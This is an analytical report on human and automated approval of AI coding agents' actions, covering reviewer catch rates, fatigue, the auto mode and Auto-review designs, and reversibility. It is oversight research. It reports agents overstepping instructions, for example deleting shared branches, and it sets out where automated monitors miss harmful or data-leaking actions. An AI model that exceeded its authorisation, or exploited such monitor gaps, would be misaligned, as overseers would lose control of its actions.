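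Outside the company, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would mean that switching off prompts doesn't remove the human time that oversight takes, because some of it moves to watching the agent. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and the second most common reason for interrupting, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

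Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic regards both figures as upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. One reason Anthropic gives for the difference is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people have most often given up approval steps on the tasks where those steps would take the most time.

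### Do people finish more work without prompts?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes the most direct claim about output. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode, which has an automated reviewer, ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project) than those who don't. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic made the comparison or whether it adjusted for differences between the two groups.

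The 25% increase is plausible, since a team would see it if approvals had been taking up a fifth of its time. The example team loses a sixth of its time when a reviewer answers every request immediately, so it would gain 20% by removing approvals, and more if its reviewers were sometimes in meetings.

But the customers had chosen auto mode themselves, and in Anthropic's own autonomy study, experienced users were about twice as likely as beginners to let the agent run without manual approval. Someone with 750 sessions behind them probably gives clearer instructions, has better automated tests, and runs more agents at once, so they might well ship 25% more pull requests even with the approval prompts on. Causation may also run the other way, since developers with a lot of work to get through have the most reason to turn off interruptions.

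The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, understating the gain for users who have to wait for permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that bypasses these prompts. If the comparison group included the users who ran those sessions, many of its members had no prompts to wait for.

Pull requests are also an uncertain measure of output. An agent that runs without interruption may split its work into more of them, and a colleague still has to review each one before it goes into the main code. Estimates of the time AI saves can leave out review too. Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations that AI cuts task time by 80%, but could not count the time people spend checking the work afterwards. This figure is unrelated to the 80% of session time that agents spend waiting.

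### Agents outside Anthropic

Most of these numbers describe one company's coding agent, and agents in other businesses are often simpler. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployments in detail. It found that 68% of the deployed agents run for at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. A step might be a search or a single call to another program, so ten steps can take less than a minute.

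The survey shows that people intervene often, but not that this keeps the agents from doing more. An agent that answers insurance questions may need only six steps to draft a reply, which an employee then reads and sends. Running it for sixty steps would achieve nothing. So a business can't use the number of steps alone to work out how much oversight slows it down. It also needs to know how long the draft waits for the employee and whether the customer is waiting too.

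Wilmers and two colleagues later interviewed people at 58 other companies that use Claude. In the resulting report, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), interviewees said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. This suggests that a company that removes approval steps but changes nothing else might gain less than it hopes, though interviews can't measure how much less.

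### What older software approvals cost

Software companies had approval steps long before they had agents, and researchers have studied the effects for more than a decade. The best evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys software teams about how they release code. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) presents DORA's early results. It compares teams that needed approval for every release from someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change advisory board, with teams that relied on peer review, needed approval only for high-risk changes, or had no approval process.

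Teams with outside approval released less often and took longer to deploy changes and recover from failures, yet their changes failed just as often as other teams' changes. Teams that relied on colleagues' review, or had no approval process, performed better overall. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no measurable difference. In its 2019 report, DORA found that organisations with heavyweight approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the slowest and least stable performers, and again found no sign that those processes reduced failures.

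These are correlations in survey answers, and a company may set up an approval board because it has had a bad outage, which would make boards look less effective than they are. That bias less easily explains why several years of surveys found no benefit at all. A stronger reason for caution is that a change advisory board is very different from a developer at a terminal. The board may meet once a week, and its members often know little about the code, while the developer knows the project and can answer in seconds. DORA's results are evidence against approval by people who are far from the work, but they don't show that all approval is useless.

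Code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it joins the main code, is a closer comparison. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed nine million reviewed changes at Google and found that the median change got through the whole process in under four hours. Earlier studies it cites found medians of about 15 to 20 hours at AMD, at Microsoft and in the Chrome OS project.

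Reviewers spent very little of that time reading. The median Google developer reviewed about four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours on them, or roughly 40 minutes each. Most of the delay therefore came from waiting for a reviewer to respond or for the author to make corrections. Developers could work on something else while they waited, but an agent stopped at a prompt can't unless somebody gives it another task. A four-hour review may therefore take almost no working time from a developer but half a working day from an agent that sits idle.

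AI-written code has increased the number of changes to review. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (Faros AI, 2025) analysed records from more than 10,000 developers and found that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it has an interest in finding bottlenecks. Teams that adopt AI heavily also differ from others in many ways. In DORA's 2024 survey, by contrast, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with code reviews that were about 3% faster.

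The two results can both be right. DORA asked people about their experience when AI use was still modest, and AI can help reviewers understand a change. Faros measured elapsed time on teams that were producing nearly twice as many changes. When reviewers are already busy, faster reviews don't make up for twice as many changes. Volume has since grown further, at least at Anthropic. If Google's reviewers received five times as many changes, matching the growth in commits per engineer at Anthropic, and took as long over each as they did in 2018, they would spend 13 hours a week on review instead of 2.6.

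### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned similar tasks to run with or without approval steps. Anthropic measured how long agents wait, but not what they would have finished without waiting. The 25% figure compares people who chose different settings, and DORA compares organisations that chose different processes. Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment on permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers, but it measured whether they noticed a dangerous command. Every tester saw prompts, so there was no group without them to compare speeds with.

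A 2025 trial by METR shows how such an experiment could work. METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, the developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved too much for the 19% figure to be useful today. But the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason not to estimate how much approvals slow work by asking developers how annoying they find them.

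The same design would work for approval prompts if they were randomly turned on or off for each task. The trial would have to be larger than METR's, because some tasks take many times as long as others and the effect may be small. Suppose one task in six takes more than 2.7 times as long as the typical task. A researcher would then need about 470 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a delay like the example team's, where each action takes six minutes instead of five. For a 10% delay, the researcher would need about 1,700 tasks in each group.

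Few software teams could spare that many tasks for a study, but Anthropic, which had already analysed half a million turns to study why agents stop, could have run one in August 2026. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for many customers, but not for those on Enterprise plans. Comparing these two groups before and after that date would be better than comparing volunteers with everyone else. It would have been better still to switch the default on for a randomly chosen half of accounts a few weeks earlier.

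## How many harmful actions do human approvers catch?

To decide whether its approval steps are worth keeping, a team needs to know how much harm they prevent as well as how much delay they add. With ten reviewers who answer at once, the example team completes 800 actions a day instead of 960, and about 0.8 of those 800 are harmful. If the reviewers catch every harmful action, the team gives up 200 actions of output for each one they stop. That is worthwhile if the harmful action would have deleted a customer database, but not if someone could have repaired the damage in ten minutes. If the reviewers catch only half, the team gives up 400 actions for each one they stop, even though the agents wait just as long.

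### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct measurement of the catch rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

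Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
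|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Adding the testers as a second check after the reviewer would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

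Suppose the example team's reviewers do as well as the testers, and the agents run for long enough each day to complete all 960 actions. Reviewing every action takes 16 hours a day. The reviewers stop 0.13 of the 0.96 harmful actions expected each day and let through 0.83. They catch one harmful action about every eight working days, after 123 hours of reviewing. A reviewer who missed nothing would catch one after 17 hours. If the team keeps to its eight-hour day, it completes about 1,470 fewer actions for each harmful one its reviewers stop.

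### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers probably caught fewer harmful commands than they would have on their own code. They had no work of their own to lose, they did not know which commands were normal for the project, and they could reasonably assume that a test environment contained nothing worth protecting.

Other features of the experiment probably raised the catch rate. People tend to be more careful when someone is evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. Real harmful actions can look more innocent. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. Dangerous prompts were also much more frequent in the experiment, at one per session, than the example team's one in 1,000, and people find rare targets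 harder to spot.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 1,053 answers are independent and the margin of error is only about two percentage points. But one answer per person doesn't show whether every tester catches one command in seven or one tester in seven catches them all. An employer would need a different system in the first case but could choose better reviewers in the second. The decline over a session suggests that attention explains at least part of the result.

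Anthropic was also promoting its own product, since it published the figures in the announcement that made automated review the default. This bias is more likely to have inflated the model's score than to have lowered the testers'. Anthropic built the automated reviewer to block destructive and irreversible actions, and the commands it chose as clearly dangerous were probably of that kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, missing 17% of them.

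The experiment has no false alarm rate either. A reviewer who refused 89% of all requests at random would also have stopped 89% of the dangerous ones. The automated reviewer is far more selective than that, since the earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. But *Shall We Approve?* (2026) shows why a catch rate alone can mislead. It paired each dangerous task with a safe one that had the same request and the same command but a harmless tool behind it. Automated approvers that judged only the text blocked both alike. A person who reads only the command can't tell the two apart either, however carefully they read.

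Some of these biases raise the measured catch rate and others lower it, and nobody knows how large they are. An engineer approving changes to a live database may well do much better than the testers did. But even reviewers with three times the testers' catch rate would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

### Other tests of human reviewers

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, independently found a very different result. Yan recruited 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, purchases, personal data and the like. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually refused 142 of the 238 requests to take these seven actions, or 60%.

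That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, even though the participants had less technical knowledge. The conditions were much easier, though. More than a third of the actions should have been refused, so participants had reason to be suspicious. Eighteen requests are too few to tire anyone. Participants had also practised judging examples of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information before the simulated day began. They could check each action against a task they understood, whereas even a programmer may struggle to understand a shell command.

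In Yan's study, the automated reviewer did no better than people. It blocked about 54% of the overreaching actions, which is six points from the human rate and well within the margin of error. This shows that replacing a person with a model doesn't guarantee a higher catch rate. It doesn't refute Anthropic's 89%, because Yan tested a different system on different actions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The percentages also depend on which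 sessions were flagged. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions under automated review, the rate of serious harm there would look lower than it was.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 report, and 97% according to its August report. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. An approval rate is poor evidence for this, although it may well be true.

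In the example team, one action in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that action and approve 99.9% of requests, just 0.1 percentage points less than a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. Compared with the perfect reviewer, users who approve 97% of requests refuse too many, because at most one of the 30 they turn down per 1,000 is harmful.

People may also refuse a harmless command because it is pointless or because they want the agent to solve the problem differently. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that tools distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting the whole approach. Until tools record that difference, readers can learn little about safety from a log of refusals.

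After 50 prompts, testers refused a clearly dangerous command about 5% of the time. Ordinary users, whose prompts are nearly all for harmless commands, refuse 3% of them. The two groups differ, but if testers at that point also refused about 3% of harmless commands, they could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is harder to interpret. Many users have given standing permission for routine commands, so the remaining prompts should be for less routine ones, which should lower the approval rate. It could have risen instead because users grew tired of reviewing prompts or because better models propose fewer bad commands. Automated review also became available in the meantime, so the people who still see prompts may be a different group.

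*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, gives clearer evidence of inattention. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This is serious because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code they review afterwards.

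In a survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, possibly because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The survey can't confirm that explanation, and its volunteers don't represent developers in general. But the result doesn't support the idea that telling people about the risks is enough to make them careful.

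### Why people miss harmful requests

One cause is that harmful actions are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. When half the images contained a tool, volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30%. They also gave up sooner, often before they would typically have found a tool. An approver who has seen 999 harmless commands has even more reason to expect another than a volunteer who has seen 99 harmless images. The percentages don't apply directly to approvers, because reading a command is a different task from searching an image, but the pattern fits the gap between Yan's results and Anthropic's.

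Repetition adds to the problem, even when the warnings matter. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. Permission prompts are especially likely to have this effect, because the box and the buttons stay the same and only a line of text changes. This is probably part of why the testers' catch rate fell during a session. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If it didn't choose at random, some of the fall may reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly get through more prompts.

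Approval fatigue can also lead to permissions that nobody meant to give, if a tool learns a permanent rule from repeated approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who keeps approving the same kind of request may be tired of being asked rather than happy with the action.

People also defer to automated advice, and a request for approval is a kind of advice, because the agent has already decided that the command is a good idea. To measure this effect among experts, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts a data set and a coding agent. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Afterwards,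 77% repeated the agent's arguments as their reasons, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't wrong to agree. The trial shows how easily an agent can settle a close question, but not that experts would accept a harmful action. Medical screening provides closer evidence, because a scan either contains a cancer or it doesn't. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six is a small sample, but the result is a reason to doubt that expertise alone protects a reviewer.

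Reviewers are also bad at noticing that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found defects that made a check fail, but when all the checks passed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A harmful command waiting for approval resembles a defect that passes every check, since nothing has failed yet. Reviewers may therefore sincerely but wrongly tell a manager that they are paying attention.

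### Can asking more often make a system less safe?

If reviewers tire, each unnecessary request uses up attention that a later one may need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model of this. A guard, which is software that decides when to ask a person, gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous one depends on how many requests they have already seen:

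chance of a catch = 1 − 0.02 × (requests seen − capacity)

The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is 100% until they reach capacity, then falls to a minimum of 20%. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests, the chance is 100% through the 25th request, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

A higher threshold means the guard itself lets more dangerous actions through. A lower one means the reviewer gets more requests, tires sooner and misses more. Turan ran the model on 125 actions and looked for the threshold that let through the fewest dangerous ones:

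| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything was worse in all three cases. With a perfect, tireless reviewer, however, the guard did best by asking about almost everything, because Turan counts letting through a forbidden action as 50 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question.

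The result holds only if the guard can tell better than chance which actions are dangerous. If it can't, an extra request is as likely to be harmful as any other, and even a tired reviewer has some chance of catching it. Sending more requests then catches more harmful actions, though each catch takes longer. Extra requests reduce safety when they are mostly harmless and tire the reviewer before a riskier one arrives.

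For the example team, reviewing only the actions a guard selects can stop more harmful actions than reviewing everything, if the guard selects well enough. Suppose two reviewers split the day's 960 actions, and each catches 17% of the harmful ones in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly like Anthropic's testers. Together they stop about 0.06 harmful actions a day. If a guard instead selects 50 actions that include half of the harmful ones, a single fresh reviewer stops about 0.08 a day, in 50 minutes instead of 16 hours, even though the other 910 actions run unchecked. To stop more than full review does, the guard has to include at least 37% of the harmful actions in its 50, compared with the 5% that random selection would include.

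Turan's data support the model much less than this arithmetic might suggest. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to people, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The 125 actions were deliberately difficult. Turan labelled them alone and judged 83 dangerous enough to need approval or a block, whereas nearly all real requests are harmless. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, as a person can by taking a break.

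Whether an action is harmful is itself open to dispute. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. A team therefore has to choose whose definition of "harmful" to use before it can measure its catch rate.

Anthropic's experiment supports the direction of the curve but not its starting point. Its testers caught only about 17% of harmful actions when fresh, so their catch rate had much less room to fall with fatigue than that of Turan's perfect reviewer. Fewer prompts don't by themselves make people refuse more. In Yan's study, some participants wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but stopped only 40% of the overreaching actions, compared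 with 60% for those who saw every prompt. They had mostly chosen "ask" and then said yes when asked. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but the two groups differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the cause.

### Does working with agents weaken oversight?

A break can relieve fatigue within a session, but it would not fix the slower problem that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which heavy use of agents erodes users' reviewing skills. They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer", and they blame the design of agents as much as the habits of users. A user has to get a task done while judging whether each step is safe, and sees the work mostly through the agent's own account of it.

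They also describe how training could make this problem worse. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that a system is working well, and may train the next version on them. Tired users approve plans that are short, confident and easy to skim, so agents trained on those approvals may learn to produce more plans like that, which would make careful review even harder.

The argument is plausible, but some parts have better evidence than others. Research on automation and on AI-assisted writing supports the claim that people lose skills they don't use. Mitchell and colleagues infer from how developers train models that the feedback loop could occur, but they don't show it happening. They also don't compare the catch rates of people who have used agents for different lengths of time. Anthropic could have provided some evidence on this by breaking down its testers' results by experience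 with coding agents.

Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve less often than beginners but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This is the main evidence that working with agents doesn't simply make people passive.

But the difference is only four turns in 100, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The reasons people gave for interrupting the agent matter more than how often they did it. Anthropic's model attributed 32% of interruptions to missing technical context or corrections. Others came from users who already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some corrections may have stopped harmful actions, but the study doesn't count those, so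 the 9% interruption rate doesn't show what share of harmful actions users catch.

Interrupting also requires the person to be watching at the right moment. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. If the agent deletes a shared branch, the command may finish before the developer reads it.

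## Which actions can go ahead without a person?

A fresh reviewer who sees 50 well-chosen requests can stop more harmful actions than two tired reviewers who see all 960, but the other 910 then run unchecked. Tiered autonomy is a way to choose which requests to review based on their risk.

Whether an action can go ahead without a person usually depends on whether someone can undo it, how far the damage can spread, and how soon anyone would notice a mistake. An agent can rename a variable in its own project folder without asking, because the developer can restore the old name, nobody else uses the folder, and a failed test will probably reveal a mistake within minutes. It should wait for a person's approval before it emails patients' records to an address it found by searching. The decision is harder when these factors conflict. A developer can reverse a change to a billing formula in seconds,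 but if nobody notices the error for a month, thousands of customers will have paid the wrong amount.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes criteria for automating actions in software security. It ranks reversibility first because reversibility "converts an error into a cost". It also compares the time left for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there is too little time for a review, the designer must either let the system act without approval or not automate the action.

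### What counts as reversible

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, regardless of who authorises it. For example, a payment to the wrong account is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for undoing an action completely. Someone must have a full record of how things were before, the agent or its user must already have the authority to restore them, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change. A public message therefore can't be completely undone once a stranger has read it, even with a backup.

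Restoring the old state can also do damage. In one test, an agent edited a file, a simulated colleague then edited it too, and restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work. In another, removing a database table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. A change can therefore stop being safely reversible once other people start to build on it, even if the backup is intact.

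The details of an action often determine how far the damage spreads, so a list of safe and unsafe tools isn't enough. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an email as more severe if it goes to someone outside the organisation, although the agent uses the same tool either way. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database command starting with "SELECT", which normally only reads data, can call a function that changes something.

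Mistakes can take a long time to show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed agent runs. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run and took a median of another 67% of the run to become visible. In an eight-hour run starting at 9 a.m., a mistake made at about 10:30 would not be visible until nearly 4 p.m. Restoring the agent's own saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, which the restored agent would have followed again. A language model annotated the runs. Most of them were attempts to answer research questions, so the percentages may be different for coding agents.

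### How many actions are irreversible?

In its February autonomy study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls on its public interface and estimated that 0.8% appeared irreversible. A tool call is one use of a tool by an agent, such as sending an email to a customer. If the example team's agents were typical, about eight of their 960 daily actions would be irreversible, and a person could review those in eight minutes.

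The estimate is probably too low for many businesses. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version control keeps old copies of files, and a coding agent that edits a file forty times adds forty calls to the count. The sample covers one provider's customers, and Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from tests and simulations. A language model judged each call separately, so it could miss harm caused by a combination of calls, such as when an agent reads a salary file and then posts the salaries in a message.

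Software can partly account for such sequences. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats any outgoing message as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks traceable to a particular action. The rule would have required a person's approval for that action in all 29 attacks, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that required approval for every change. It added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 that the simpler rule produced in 1,209 harmless runs. The rule flagged the 11 additional attacks only because it counts visiting a web page as reading data, so a company that treats web browsing as safe would miss them.

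Whether an action needs approval also depends on who labels the tool. Software makers can label their own tools as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared those labels with their own classification of 481 tools and found that the two disagreed on 118. Under the makers' labels, 20 tools that the researchers classified as needing a person's approval would have run without it, and 41 that they classified as safe to run without approval would have required it. The researchers' labels aren't a reliable standard either. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 moved to a more cautious class.

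### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Auto mode is a widely used example of tiered autonomy. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. The developer in the opening example, whose sessions began in Manual mode, would therefore get auto mode by default after updating.

When the agent proposes an action, the software first checks the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it, or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest permissions, such as a rule that allows every command starting with "python", because a Python program can do almost anything. Users had written many such rules to avoid prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit among a sizable minority of users at OpenAI.

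If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, apart from a list of protected files. Anthropic reasons that the user can review these edits later through version control. That works only if version control has a copy of the earlier file, so before a command that would discard unsaved changes, the software now looks for such changes and passes the result to the automated reviewer.

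Everything else goes to that reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The reviewer is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes those so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for example, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

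By default, the reviewer blocks production releases, mass deletion in cloud storage, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again.

These limits make sense because the reviewer rarely blocks harmless actions. At the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March, three false alarms in a row would happen by chance about once in 16 million tries, so a run of three blocks nearly always has a common cause. A person needs to check whether the agent is pursuing something it shouldn't or the reviewer doesn't know enough about the company's systems, which Anthropic says is the usual explanation.

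### Why two stages are faster than one

The automated reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer, and its instructions are to block when in doubt. The second examines only the actions that the first flagged. It receives the same information but reasons in writing before it decides, which is slower.

Suppose the quick answer takes one second and the careful one takes ten. (Anthropic hasn't published the real times.) Careful review of 10,000 harmless actions would take almost 28 hours of computing. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, so the two stages together would take about five hours for 10,000 quick answers and 850 careful ones. The first stage has to be the cautious one because the second can correct a false alarm but can't catch a harmful action that the first stage let through.

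Anthropic tested the reviewer in March 2026 on ordinary actions by its staff, on real cases of an agent being overeager (trying to help, but going beyond what the user had authorised), and on invented attempts to leak data:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
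| Invented data leaks missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also allows some harmful actions that the first stage stopped. The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

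For the example team, the two stages together would miss about one harmful action every six working days. They would also block about four harmless actions a day. Roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes, even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. This is a good reason to send a blocked agent back to try something else. If the agent had to wait for the developer to come out of a meeting after every block, four mistakes a day could delay its work by hours.

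*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If the example team's agents stopped every 45 minutes instead of every five, and a reviewer answered at once, the team would lose about 2% of its output instead of 17%.

### Did auto mode reduce harm in real use?

The March tests measured what the reviewer blocked, but not whether users ended up with less damage. The best evidence on damage is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, in which serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. Harm counted as serious if its severity score was at least seven out of ten, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic says the rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

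But these users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and some people choose manual approval for dangerous work. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before the agent sends comments on a colleague's code. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. If many users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review just as well as the model.

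The rates are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions are flagged in each mode. Suppose serious harm occurs in six of the 10,000 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic hasn't said what share of sessions it flagged in each mode. The comparison makes it unlikely that auto mode caused a large increase in serious harm, but it doesn't show that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half.

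### OpenAI's Auto-review, and limits that need no judgement

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the agent can normally change files only in its workspace and has no network access by default. It works without asking inside those limits and must request approval to go beyond them. Since April 2026, users have been able to send those requests to a second agent instead of answering them personally. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

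Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode, but Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. At those rates the example team would see 69 requests a day without Auto-review, and one every three or four days with it.

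OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour. This is not directly comparable with the 83% in Anthropic's test, which used real cases, because Anthropic's reviewer also did better on invented ones. To test for false alarms, OpenAI measured how often its reviewer approved requests that users had approved, which was 99.1% of the time. Since many users approve by reflex, this shows that the reviewer rarely gets in their way, but not that its decisions are right.

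Like auto mode, Auto-review stops an agent that is refused repeatedly. Its limit is three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. If most requests turn out to be routine, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox, for example by letting the agent write to one more folder, before making the reviewer more lenient.

The sandbox saves more waiting than the reviewer does, since it handled 93% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot without review. In Anthropic's internal testing, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. The operating system blocks any attempt to write outside the permitted folder, without needing to determine what the command means or whether the user agreed to it. But this only limits how far damage can spread. Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and that one with a writable project folder can still damage the project.

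### Willison's objection

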